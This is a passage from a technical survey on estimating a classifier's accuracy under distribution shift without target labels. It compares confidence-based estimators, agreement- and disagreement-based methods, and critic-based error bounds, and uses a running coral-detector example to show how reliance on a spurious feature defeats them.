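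Real networks rarely rely on a wrong feature alone, since blur or unusual lighting usually affects their confidence as well. But they can come close. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models trained on data with a planted wrong feature relied on it almost exclusively when it was simple, such as background brightness or a watermark.

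### Getting more out of the model's outputs

Most later estimators keep the same premise but use more of the information in the outputs. One improvement is to calibrate each class separately. If a disease is rare, a model tends to be overconfident when it predicts "healthy" and underconfident when it predicts "ill", and a single temperature cannot correct both. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) fits separate parameters for each class and combines several confidence scores. Its tool can also estimate measures such as sensitivity, the share of ill patients whom the model flags. Such measures are needed because a model that calls everyone healthy can have high accuracy when few people are ill.

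Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, the tool reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification compared with the best earlier methods. It reduced the error by more than half in segmentation, where a model marks which parts of an image belong to an object. The tests mainly covered changes in how the images were acquired, such as different scanner settings, so they provide little evidence about models that rely on a wrong feature.

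Another approach uses the logits directly, because converting them to probabilities discards information. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) places "anchors" among the logits of held-out source examples. Fitting determines whether each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that nearby outputs are correct. An output far from every anchor counts as a random guess, so its estimated chance of being correct is one divided by the number of classes. The accuracy estimate is the average of these chances over the target data.

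The largest gain came on Office-31, where a model trained on Amazon product pictures was tested on photographs of the same kinds of object from other sources. ATC was off by 41.55 points on average and the anchors by 7.77. The guessing rule may explain part of this gain, since with 31 classes it gives an unfamiliar output only a 3% chance of being right. ATC did better on the newly collected ImageNet photographs, where it was off by 0.75 points and the anchors by 3.22.

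A third group of scores looks at all the outputs together. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, arrange the probabilities in a matrix with one row per input and one column per class. They combine confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. A model under shift often assigns too many inputs to a few classes, and this lowers dispersity even if confidence remains high. The nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, reflects both properties. For *n* inputs and *k* classes, the score is

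$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}}.$$

With two classes, the score is 1 if every output is fully confident and half the outputs fall in each class. It is about 0.71 if the model is fully confident but always gives the same answer, and 0.5 if every output is 50:50.

Deng and colleagues measured how well a straight line fitted to each score predicts true accuracy across many shifted datasets. The line explained 0.984 of the variation in accuracy for the nuclear norm and 0.891 for ATC. A related score, MaNo, which adjusts the logits and then takes a different matrix norm, reached 0.882. These figures measure the fit of the line, not the error of an accuracy estimate. To estimate accuracy from the nuclear norm, a tester must first fit the line on shifted datasets with known labels, such as corrupted copies of labelled source images. Deng and colleagues fitted the line on such copies,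 and real shifted datasets fell close to it.

Using dispersity also requires some knowledge of the true class shares. When the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one, the nuclear norm became less reliable, while average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy well. The nuclear norm has a more basic problem at the coral site, where a fully confident rock detector assigns 500 images to each class and so gets the highest possible score, 1, with an accuracy of 50%.

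These scores can also help choose between models, but ATC can be poor at this. Deng and colleagues ranked 45 models that detect tumours in tissue images. The rank correlation with true performance (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for an unrelated one) was 0.111 for ATC and 0.772 for the nuclear norm. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) found an average correlation of 0.380 for ATC across 44 chest X-ray models. Their own score, which measures how stable a model's outputs are across successive X-rays of the same patient, reached 0.715 without any target data. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ATC because they ranked the models by AUROC, whereas ATC estimates accuracy. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the model with the highest estimate is the best.

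### Asking a foundation model

If a model's outputs contain no trace of its mistakes, processing those outputs better will not reveal the mistakes, but outside evidence might. A foundation model is trained on a very large and varied collection of data, so it may not rely on a wrong feature specific to one source dataset.

Li, Zhao and colleagues use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP scores each target image against the names of all the classes. The method then rescales these scores so that CLIP's probabilities are as close as possible to the audited model's across the target data. For each image, it averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and uses the result in place of the missing label. Finally, it scores how well the audited model's output matches this substitute label and, following ATC, uses a threshold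 from labelled source data to convert the scores into an accuracy estimate.

The average estimation error was 6.53 points, compared with 8.48 for ATC and 6.72 for COTT, the best earlier method, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from a reference distribution of classes. The gain over ATC was largest where ATC's estimates are poor. With new subpopulations, the error fell from 9.26 to 5.37 points on Living-17 and from 8.85 to 6.66 on Nonliving-26. With familiar subpopulations, the error rose on both datasets.

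Li, Zhao and colleagues also replaced CLIP's answers with random ones, and the error rose only to 8.10 points, which they take as a sign of robustness. It also means that about a fifth of the improvement over ATC did not depend on anything CLIP had learned. A moderate average error therefore does not show that the foundation model can do the task.

Independence is the more serious concern, because a foundation model can rely on the same wrong feature as the audited model. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) asked LLaVA, an early model that answers questions about images, whether the bird in each picture was a waterbird or a landbird. LLaVA was right on only 4% of the landbirds pictured against water. Used as a reference, it would have confirmed almost all the mistakes that a classifier that detects water makes on those pictures.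 Newer models may do better on birds, but a tester would need labels to establish this for each task.

Confidence weighting adds another difficulty because an audited model that is confident and wrong gets a large weight in the stand-in for the label. The method then partly checks the model against its own predictions.

### Tests on datasets built around a wrong feature

Few studies have directly tested these estimators on wrong features. Liu and colleagues tested them on Waterbirds, a set of composite images of birds on land or water backgrounds. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports that 95% of the training images match the bird to its usual background, and that the test images break this link. All the estimators did well, with errors of 1.55 points for ATC, 0.78 for average confidence and 0.32 for the better version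 of the anchors.

This result is weaker evidence for the estimators than it looks, because the design made their task easy. Liu and colleagues calibrated them on the dataset's own validation images. In the standard version of Waterbirds, those images pair birds and backgrounds about equally, as the test images do. The estimators therefore had labelled examples of the shift they had to handle. A team that only has data with the correlation intact would not have such examples.

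The closest case in the 2022 comparison is probably CivilComments, in which a model labels online comments as toxic or not, and the mention of a particular group of people can act as a wrong feature. ATC again had the lowest error, at 7.14 points, against 11.03 for average confidence and 16.65 for two-model disagreement. Its error was still several times larger than on the new ImageNet photographs.

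Other studies looked at whether confidence is low on the inputs where a wrong feature misleads the model. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) examined a classifier that labels portraits of celebrities as young or old, in a dataset where most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. Young men made up 32% of the young people but 57% of the classifier's mistakes in that group, and old women made up 40% of the old people but 55% of the mistakes in theirs. Low confidence helped to pick out these young men and old women, but a simple program trained on labelled mistakes did so considerably better.

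Language models show a similar pattern. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested models including GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA 2 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their confidence was rarely below 60%, and it exceeded their accuracy by a wider margin on datasets containing shortcuts, such as negation words that suggest a contradiction, than on the standard dataset. DoC would overestimate accuracy here because it assumes that the margin stays the same. Newer models may be better calibrated.

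### When to use the check

Confidence-based estimation is a sensible first alarm because it takes almost no effort. It works well for shifts such as blur, noise or a new camera, which make the intended feature harder to detect and so lower the model's confidence. A large drop in estimated accuracy is a good reason to pause deployment and investigate. A high estimate is much weaker evidence that the model is working as intended, because a model that relies entirely on a wrong feature also produces one.

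If the target data change gradually, repeating the estimate as the data change helps. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method that follows such a shift from the original labelled data, attaches an uncertainty to each estimate, and requests a few new labels when that uncertainty becomes too large. If nobody can supply those labels, the tester can at least treat the growing uncertainty as a signal to stop trusting the estimate.

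Several warning signs need no target labels:

- The model makes almost no mistakes on the source data, or has nearly the same confidence on every input. ATC then has too little to set a threshold with.
- Confidence does not separate right from wrong outputs on the held-out source data. An AUROC near 0.5 for this task means that the estimators have no signal even before the shift.
- The estimators disagree. In the toy model, the three estimates of the error were within 7 points of each other when ATC was right, and between 21 and 34 points apart when the intended feature had become weaker. Agreement is less informative, because all three can miss the same mistakes.
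- The target data contain new kinds of object within the old classes, or combinations of features that the source data lack.

If the correlation is incomplete, a tester who suspects a particular feature can check the estimate more directly on the source data. The tester resamples the labelled examples so that misleading ones make up 90% instead of 10%, keeps the original threshold, and compares the estimated error with the true error. Both would be 18% for the toy classifier with equal weights, but the one that ignores the intended feature would have an estimated error of 0% and a true error of 90%. If the correlation is complete, there are no misleading examples to resample, so this check is impossible in the case where a confidence-based estimate is least trustworthy.

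## Estimating accuracy from how often models agree

If two models give different answers about the same image, at least one of them is wrong. A tester can count these disagreements without labels and use them to help estimate accuracy without relying on any model's confidence. If two models disagree on 50% of the target images, their error rates must add up to at least 50%. But agreement doesn't show that the models are accurate, since two models that never disagree could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. To estimate accuracy from agreement, the tester has to assume something about how the models' mistakes overlap.

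### Two runs of the same training

In the simplest procedure, the tester trains the same network twice on the same source data, changing only the random seed. The estimated error rate is the share of target inputs on which the two copies disagree.

Two copies of a model need not disagree as often as they err. If each has an error rate of *ε*, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0 (they make the same mistakes) to 2*ε* (they have no mistakes in common). *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that it is close to *ε* when the test images come from the source distribution. Among networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, copies that differed only in their starting weights were wrong on 33.7% of test images on average and disagreed on 30.7%. Copies that also had different training images were wrong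 on 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%.

Jiang and colleagues call this match the generalization disagreement equality. They proved that it holds on average over many training runs if the ensemble of runs is calibrated. The ensemble's confidence in "coral" is the share of runs that answer "coral". Calibration means that, among all images where this share is *q*, a fraction *q* show coral.

The proof for two classes is short. On images where a share *q* of runs answer "coral", two randomly chosen runs disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), because one must answer "coral" and the other "no coral". Calibration implies that a fraction *q* of these images show coral, so the right answer is distributed like the answer of one more run. A random run is wrong with probability 1 − *q* on the images that show coral and with probability *q* on the rest. Its error rate is therefore *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*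 = 2*q*(1 − *q*), the same as the disagreement rate. With *q* = 0.9, both are 18%.

According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), the equality follows almost trivially once calibration is written in a suitable form. The estimate therefore depends on the same kind of assumption as average confidence, applied to an ensemble instead of a single model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration on the target data requires target labels, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

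Calibration sometimes holds after a shift. The team also used PACS, a dataset that shows seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, training on one style and testing on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in all but three of the twelve pairs of training and test styles. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs. The team could not tell from the unlabelled images which pairs would fail.

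### Agreement-on-the-line

A second procedure uses many models and does not require agreement to equal accuracy. It builds on a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. On many benchmarks, in a plot of many models' target accuracy against their source accuracy, the points lie close to a straight line. With this line, one could estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting the line requires target labels.

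Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line, and agreement needs no labels. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect several networks trained for the task and measure each one's accuracy on held-out source data.
2. For every pair of networks, measure the agreement on source data and on target data.
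3. Apply the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to all these shares. It converts a share into the number of standard deviations at which a normal curve has accumulated that share, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The points fit a straight line better on this scale.
4. Fit a line with slope *a* and intercept *b* through the transformed agreements, and check that the points lie close to it.
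5. Apply the line to each network's source accuracy *A*ₛ and transform the result back:

$$\hat A_t=\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_s)+b\big).$$

Suppose that *a* is 0.8, *b* is −0.2 and a network has a source accuracy of 90%. Transforming the source accuracy gives 1.28, the line maps this to 0.83, and transforming back gives an estimated target accuracy of about 80%.

This version, ALine-S, uses the target agreements only to find the line. A refinement called ALine-D also uses them to estimate each network's own deviation from it. Write *vᵢ* for the transformed source accuracy of network *i*, *uᵢ* for its unknown transformed target accuracy, and *gˢᵢⱼ* and *gᵗᵢⱼ* for the transformed source and target agreements of networks *i* and *j*. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then for every pair

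$$\frac{u_i+u_j}{2}=g^{t}_{ij}+a\left(\frac{v_i+v_j}{2}-g^{s}_{ij}\right).$$

We can measure every term on the right-hand side without target labels. Three or more networks give enough equations to solve for the target accuracies by least squares.

The next table gives average estimation errors in percentage points. The R² column gives the share of the variation in the transformed agreements that the line explains. A tester can calculate R² without target labels.

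| Shift | R² of the agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Two-model disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| Tissue images from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 6.79 |
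| Wildlife cameras at new locations (iWildCam) | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 | 7.35 |

The main advantage of this method is that users can tell its estimates may be less accurate when the agreements between models don't follow a line. On the last two datasets, neither the agreements nor the accuracies followed a line, and the errors were larger. ALine-D still beat ATC on both, although average confidence did slightly better than ALine-D on the wildlife images, with an error of 4.46 points.

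However, the estimate can be wrong even when both lines fit well. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement and accuracy lines each fitted almost perfectly, but they differed. For a network with a source accuracy of 95%, the published slopes and intercepts imply a target accuracy of 87.6% from the agreement line and 83.6% from the accuracy line. On CIFAR-10.1, the corresponding figures are 88.6% and 87.9%. Telling these two cases apart would have required target labels.

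The lines also seem to match only for neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that agreement often followed a line for other kinds of model too, such as random forests, but with a different slope and intercept.

The models can be snapshots saved during a single training run. Baek and colleagues estimated accuracy this way with average errors of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on the new ImageNet photographs. Copies of a foundation model that are trained only briefly from the same pretrained weights may be too similar. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of making the copies differ. Starting each copy with a different random final layer reliably produced the pattern, but changing the order or selection of the training examples did not. Models pretrained on different datasets could also show it.

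### What wrong features do to the line

No theorem guarantees that real shifts produce such a line, and wrong features are one known reason they may not. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets. About 90% of the training examples in each dataset belonged to a majority group and the rest to a minority, but the two groups were equally common in the test data. In three datasets, the minority broke a correlation found in the majority (for example, the minority cats were outdoors when most cats were indoors), while in the other three it was just rare.

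Agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly when there was no wrong feature. When there was one, both followed a curve instead of a line, and the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so agreement systematically overestimated accuracy. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models all picked up the same correlation to varying degrees and therefore made similar mistakes. When they strengthened the correlation while keeping the number of training images fixed, the curve bent more. A bend in a plot of agreements is therefore a reason to suspect that the models rely on a wrong feature.

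Mislabelled training examples can break the usual relation between source and target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested this on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. The relation broke down when the networks fitted all the wrong labels in their training data. It held when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong ones.

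Even where the overall line fits very well, it may fail to describe much of the data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found datasets on which models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same reversal inside benchmarks that seem to follow the line. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which accuracy correlates most negatively with source accuracy across models. They measured the final correlation on models that were not used in the search.

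On chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 target images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). The overall upward trend therefore came from the remaining 23%. In other datasets, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 covered 47% of a collection of online comments, 41% of the tissue images from one hospital and 6% of PACS.

Such a search could be collecting hard or mislabelled examples, so Salaudeen and colleagues also tested the examples that the models most often got wrong. The correlation was near zero on those examples and stayed strongly positive on random subsets. On the X-rays, the correlation stayed negative, though its strength changed, when the search and the final measurement used different model architectures. These results are good evidence of a systematic pattern, but they don't identify the feature responsible. A negative correlation also doesn't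 show how much accuracy is lost, since the models with the best source scores might do only slightly worse on the subset.

OODSelect needs target labels, so it can't serve as a check in deployment. It is relevant here because an agreement line could estimate average accuracy well and still mislead anyone who used it to choose a model for a particular kind of input. At the coral site, a team that cares about coral on sand should at least calculate agreement separately on the sand images.

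### Recovering accuracy from three independent judges

The third procedure needs no source data. It uses three judges, which can be models or people, and assumes that they make mistakes independently.

Let the answer "coral" be +1 and "no coral" be −1, and let *y* be the right answer. Let *rᵢ* be +1 when judge *i* is right and −1 when it is wrong, so that its answer is *rᵢy*. If judge *i* has accuracy *Aᵢ*, the average of *rᵢ* is *mᵢ* = 2*Aᵢ* − 1.

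Now multiply the answers of judges 1 and 2. The product is *r*₁*r*₂*y*², which equals *r*₁*r*₂ because *y*² is always 1. It is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is *c*₁₂ = 2 × agreement − 1, which needs no labels. If the mistakes are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages. The three pairs then give

$$c_{12}=m_1m_2,\qquad c_{13}=m_1m_3,\qquad c_{23}=m_2m_3,$$

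and multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

$$2A_1-1=m_1=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}.$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the images, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of *c* are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For judge 1, the calculation is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

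This method depends heavily on its assumptions. The judges must be better than chance, because accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%. No pair's *c* can be close to zero, since the formula divides by it.

Each judge must also be equally accurate on both labels. Suppose that half the images show coral and that each of three judges is right on 100% of those and 60% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 80%. All the mistakes then occur on images without coral. Even if the mistakes are independent within each label, the judges agree more often than they would if each were 80% accurate on both labels, so the formula overestimates their accuracy as 86%.

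Independence is the hardest condition to meet. It requires that, among images with the same label, a mistake by one model doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Having some blurred images is enough to violate this, because they are harder for every model.

The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knew the true entries. Their method alternates between estimating the right answers, with more weight given to observers who seem reliable, and re-estimating each observer's reliability from those answers. It fits separate error rates for each true label, so it doesn't need the equal-accuracy condition, but it still needs independence.

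*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) applied the principle to a single model under distribution shift. The method assumes that the input has three parts, or "views", that are independent of each other once the label is fixed. For a seabed survey, these might be a photograph, a sonar echo and a chemical reading of the water. This assumption differs in kind from covariate or label shift, because the target data can otherwise look very different from the source data. Baek and colleagues list other variants that use the whole covariance matrix of many classifiers' answers, or logical constraints between them.

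### Three rock detectors

Suppose a team trains three coral classifiers with different seeds, and all three learn to detect rocks instead of coral. At the new site, they agree on all 1,000 images.

The two runs never disagree, so the estimated accuracy is 100%. The ensemble is not calibrated, because every run answers "coral" for the 500 images with rock and only half of them show coral, but detecting this requires labels. Agreement is 100% on both the source and the target data, and any line through that point maps a source accuracy of 100% to a target accuracy of 100%. The probit of 100% is infinite, so software has to cap the value just below it. For the three judges, every *c* is 1 and every estimated accuracy is 100%, although the true accuracy is 50%.

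The three-judge formula still fails if a shape detector replaces one of the rock detectors. The shape detector agrees with each rock detector on half the images, so *c* is 0 for those pairs and 1 for the two rock detectors. The formula estimates the shape detector's accuracy at 50%, although it is right on every image. For the rock detectors, the formula divides zero by zero. The raw disagreement is more useful, because it proves that at least one detector is wrong on each of 500 images.

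Methods that use an ensemble as a substitute for labels have the same weakness. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen et al., 2021) compares the audited model with an ensemble and improves that ensemble by self-training, which means training it further on target inputs with its own answers as labels. If the ensemble starts out detecting rock, self-training reinforces the mistake.

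Peer prediction, a family of scoring rules from economics, addresses the slightly different problem of how to reward honest, informative answers when nobody can check them. One simple rule scores two judges by how often they agree on the same image, minus how often their answers match on two different images picked at random. The subtraction removes the reward for always giving the most common answer. At the new site, two rock detectors agree on 100% of images and match by chance on 50%, so each scores 0.5 when paired with the other. The shape detector scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with either of them. The rule detects informative answers, but it doesn't distinguish information about coral from information about rock.

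### How often language models share mistakes

Rock detectors are an extreme case. For language models, several teams have measured how much mistakes overlap on questions with known answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem of shared errors.

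Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors, *φ̄*, was 0.391. For *k* judges, the effective number of votes is

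$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2.$$

With this correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

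Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. Many items were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 votes on a different task with fixed answers.

A correlation of this size would badly distort the three-judge formula's estimates. Suppose three judges are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions and every pair has an error correlation of 0.39. Each pair would agree on about 80.5% of questions, and the formula would put each judge's accuracy at 89%. If only judges 1 and 2 shared errors, the formula would still overestimate their accuracy at 89%, and it would underestimate the accuracy of judge 3, whose errors are independent, at 73%.

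More sophisticated ways of combining models' answers have not solved this problem. In Kohli's main test, the Dawid–Skene method was 70.7% accurate, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the same method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models both accept a false claim. On film reviews, the true rate exceeded the estimated limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

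They also proved that, as with the two coral worlds, unlabelled verdicts do not in general determine how often both models are wrong. If both models accept a claim and reject its opposite, they may both be right or both be wrong.

### Choosing models whose agreement is informative

The most obvious way to make mistakes more independent is to use models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models from five families. They call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between these errors, the rate of false agreement is

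$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, they would wrongly agree on 0.5% of false claims. If the less accurate model also made every mistake the more accurate one made, they would wrongly agree on 5%.

In one version of the test, a simple classifier read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, false agreement rose slightly. The false agreement rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models shared a family. Accuracy matters as well as independence, since about half of the false agreement came from the first term in the formula. Kohli's results are another reason not to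 rely on brand names, since the three most correlated pairs among the nine judges each combined models from different developers.

It is better to measure the overlap directly, on labelled data that resemble the target data as closely as possible. A useful figure is the share of one model's mistakes on which the other model disagrees. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, a second model disagreed on only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. If the source data contain exceptions to the correlation, such as pneumonia patients at the hospital where pneumonia is rare, the tester should calculate the figure on those exceptions, because two models that look independent on ordinary images may still fail together on them.

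Models that receive different evidence are more promising than copies that differ only in their random seeds. A sonar classifier cannot respond to the colour of rock, as a photograph classifier can, but it could still respond to the rock's hardness. A different sensor therefore prevents models from sharing a wrong feature only if that feature does not affect the sensor's data.

When the correlation is complete, a team cannot even measure how much the mistakes of the rock detector and the shape detector overlap, because neither makes any on the source data. The team has to create the difference on purpose, for instance by training a second model to disagree with the first on the target images.

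## Searching for a rival model that fits the training data but disagrees in deployment

Training more coral classifiers with different seeds may only produce more rock detectors. A tester can instead train a second model, the critic, to match the audited model's answers on the source images and disagree with it on as many target images as possible. If the search succeeds, at least two rules fit the source data but contradict each other in deployment, so the audited model may be wrong wherever they differ. If a thorough search fails, all the rules the critic could have learned that fit the source data give nearly the same answers on the target data.

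### From disagreement to an upper limit on the error

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use this search to calculate an upper limit on the target error. The disagreement discrepancy of two models is how often they disagree on target data minus how often they disagree on source data:

$$\Delta(h,h')=\mathrm{dis}_t(h,h')-\mathrm{dis}_s(h,h').$$

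The true labelling *y* can take the place of the second model. Disagreement with the true labelling is just error, so for the audited model *h*

$$\mathrm{err}_t(h)=\mathrm{err}_s(h)+\Delta(h,y).$$

This equation is exact, but the last term requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a critic *h*′, which requires none, and assume that Δ(*h*, *y*) is no larger than Δ(*h*, *h*′). They argue that nobody chose the true labels to contradict the model, whereas the tester trained the critic to do exactly that. The procedure has four steps:

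1. Record the audited model's answers on source and target inputs.
2. Train a critic to repeat those answers on the source inputs and to avoid them on the target inputs. The critic is a linear function of either the audited network's features (here, the numbers that the network computes just before its logits) or the logits themselves.
3. Repeat the training from several starting points, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on inputs that it was not trained on.
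4. Add this discrepancy to the audited model's source error, together with a correction for the limited number of inputs.

If the assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

$$\mathrm{err}_t(h)\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_s(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\delta\left(\frac{1}{2n_t}+\frac{2}{n_s}\right)},$$

where the hats mark measured values, and *n*ₛ and *n*ₜ are the numbers of held-out source and target inputs. With 1,000 of each and *δ* = 1%, the correction is 10.7 percentage points.

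The assumption about the critic takes the place of the unmeasurable term *λ* in the earlier inequality for domain adaptation.

### Three critics at the coral site

The rock detector makes no errors on the source data, so before the sampling correction, the bound on its error at the new site equals the critic's discrepancy. Its true error there is 50% if the label follows shape.

| Critic | Disagreement on source data | Disagreement on target data | Bound on the error |
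|---|---|---|---|
| Shape detector | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Rock detector that reverses its answers in the new site's water colour | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Best critic that can use only rock | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the shape detector as critic, the bound is tight. With 1,000 held-out images from each site, the correction raises it to 60.7%.

The second critic exploits a harmless difference between the sites. If the water is greener at the new site, a flexible critic can learn to repeat the rock detector's answers in blue water and reverse them in green water. The resulting bound on the error rate is 100%, which is valid but useless. The images alone can't rule out this critic, but a biologist would reject it as absurd.

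The third critic is more dangerous because its bound is wrong. Rock appears in half the images at both sites, so a critic that depends only on rock disagrees with the rock detector equally often at both, which makes the discrepancy zero. The corrected bound would be 10.7%, far below the true error of 50%. A team could get this result by training the critic on the rock detector's logits, if those logits depend only on rock.

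Restricting the critic makes absurd rivals less likely but can also exclude the true rule. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict it to linear functions because earlier research suggests that a network's features often contain enough information for a linear function to do well even after a shift. Those features may include the coral's shape, even though the rock detector doesn't use it. If training discarded the shape entirely, no critic built on these features can recover it.

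### How often the bound holds

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound with *δ* = 1% on 11 image datasets, including satellite photographs, tumour images from different hospitals and object classes with new subpopulations. The table compares the bound with two of the confidence-based estimators described earlier. "Coverage" is the share of shifts on which the true error was no higher than the estimate. The last column gives the average overestimate of accuracy on the other shifts.

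| Method | Average estimation error (points) | Coverage | Overestimate of accuracy when wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling correction | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none |

ATC's estimates are closer to the true accuracy on average, but they were too high on 70% of the shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg also tested ATC with a safety margin, evaluating it on each dataset with a margin chosen on the others. With a margin meant to give 95% coverage, ATC reached 94.4%, with the same average error as the critic on logits. When it still overestimated accuracy, it did so by 8.8 points on average.

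None of these 11 datasets was built around a planted wrong feature, so the 98.9% coverage is little evidence about a model whose logits depend only on such a feature. A critic on logits is most likely to fail on that kind of model. A critic on features is safer for this purpose, although a bound that is 28 points too high on average will often be too loose to support a decision.

### Testing the assumption about the critic

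Apart from sampling error, the bound holds if and only if the true labelling's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. Testing this assumption directly therefore requires the missing labels, which Rosenfeld and Garg had for their benchmarks. If the assumption were false, the measured error would almost always lie above the bound or only slightly below it, so an error far below the bound confirms the assumption. Among shifts with at least 500 target images, they confirmed it in 55.7% of cases for critics on features and 25.7% for critics on logits, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake in each case. The other cases were inconclusive.

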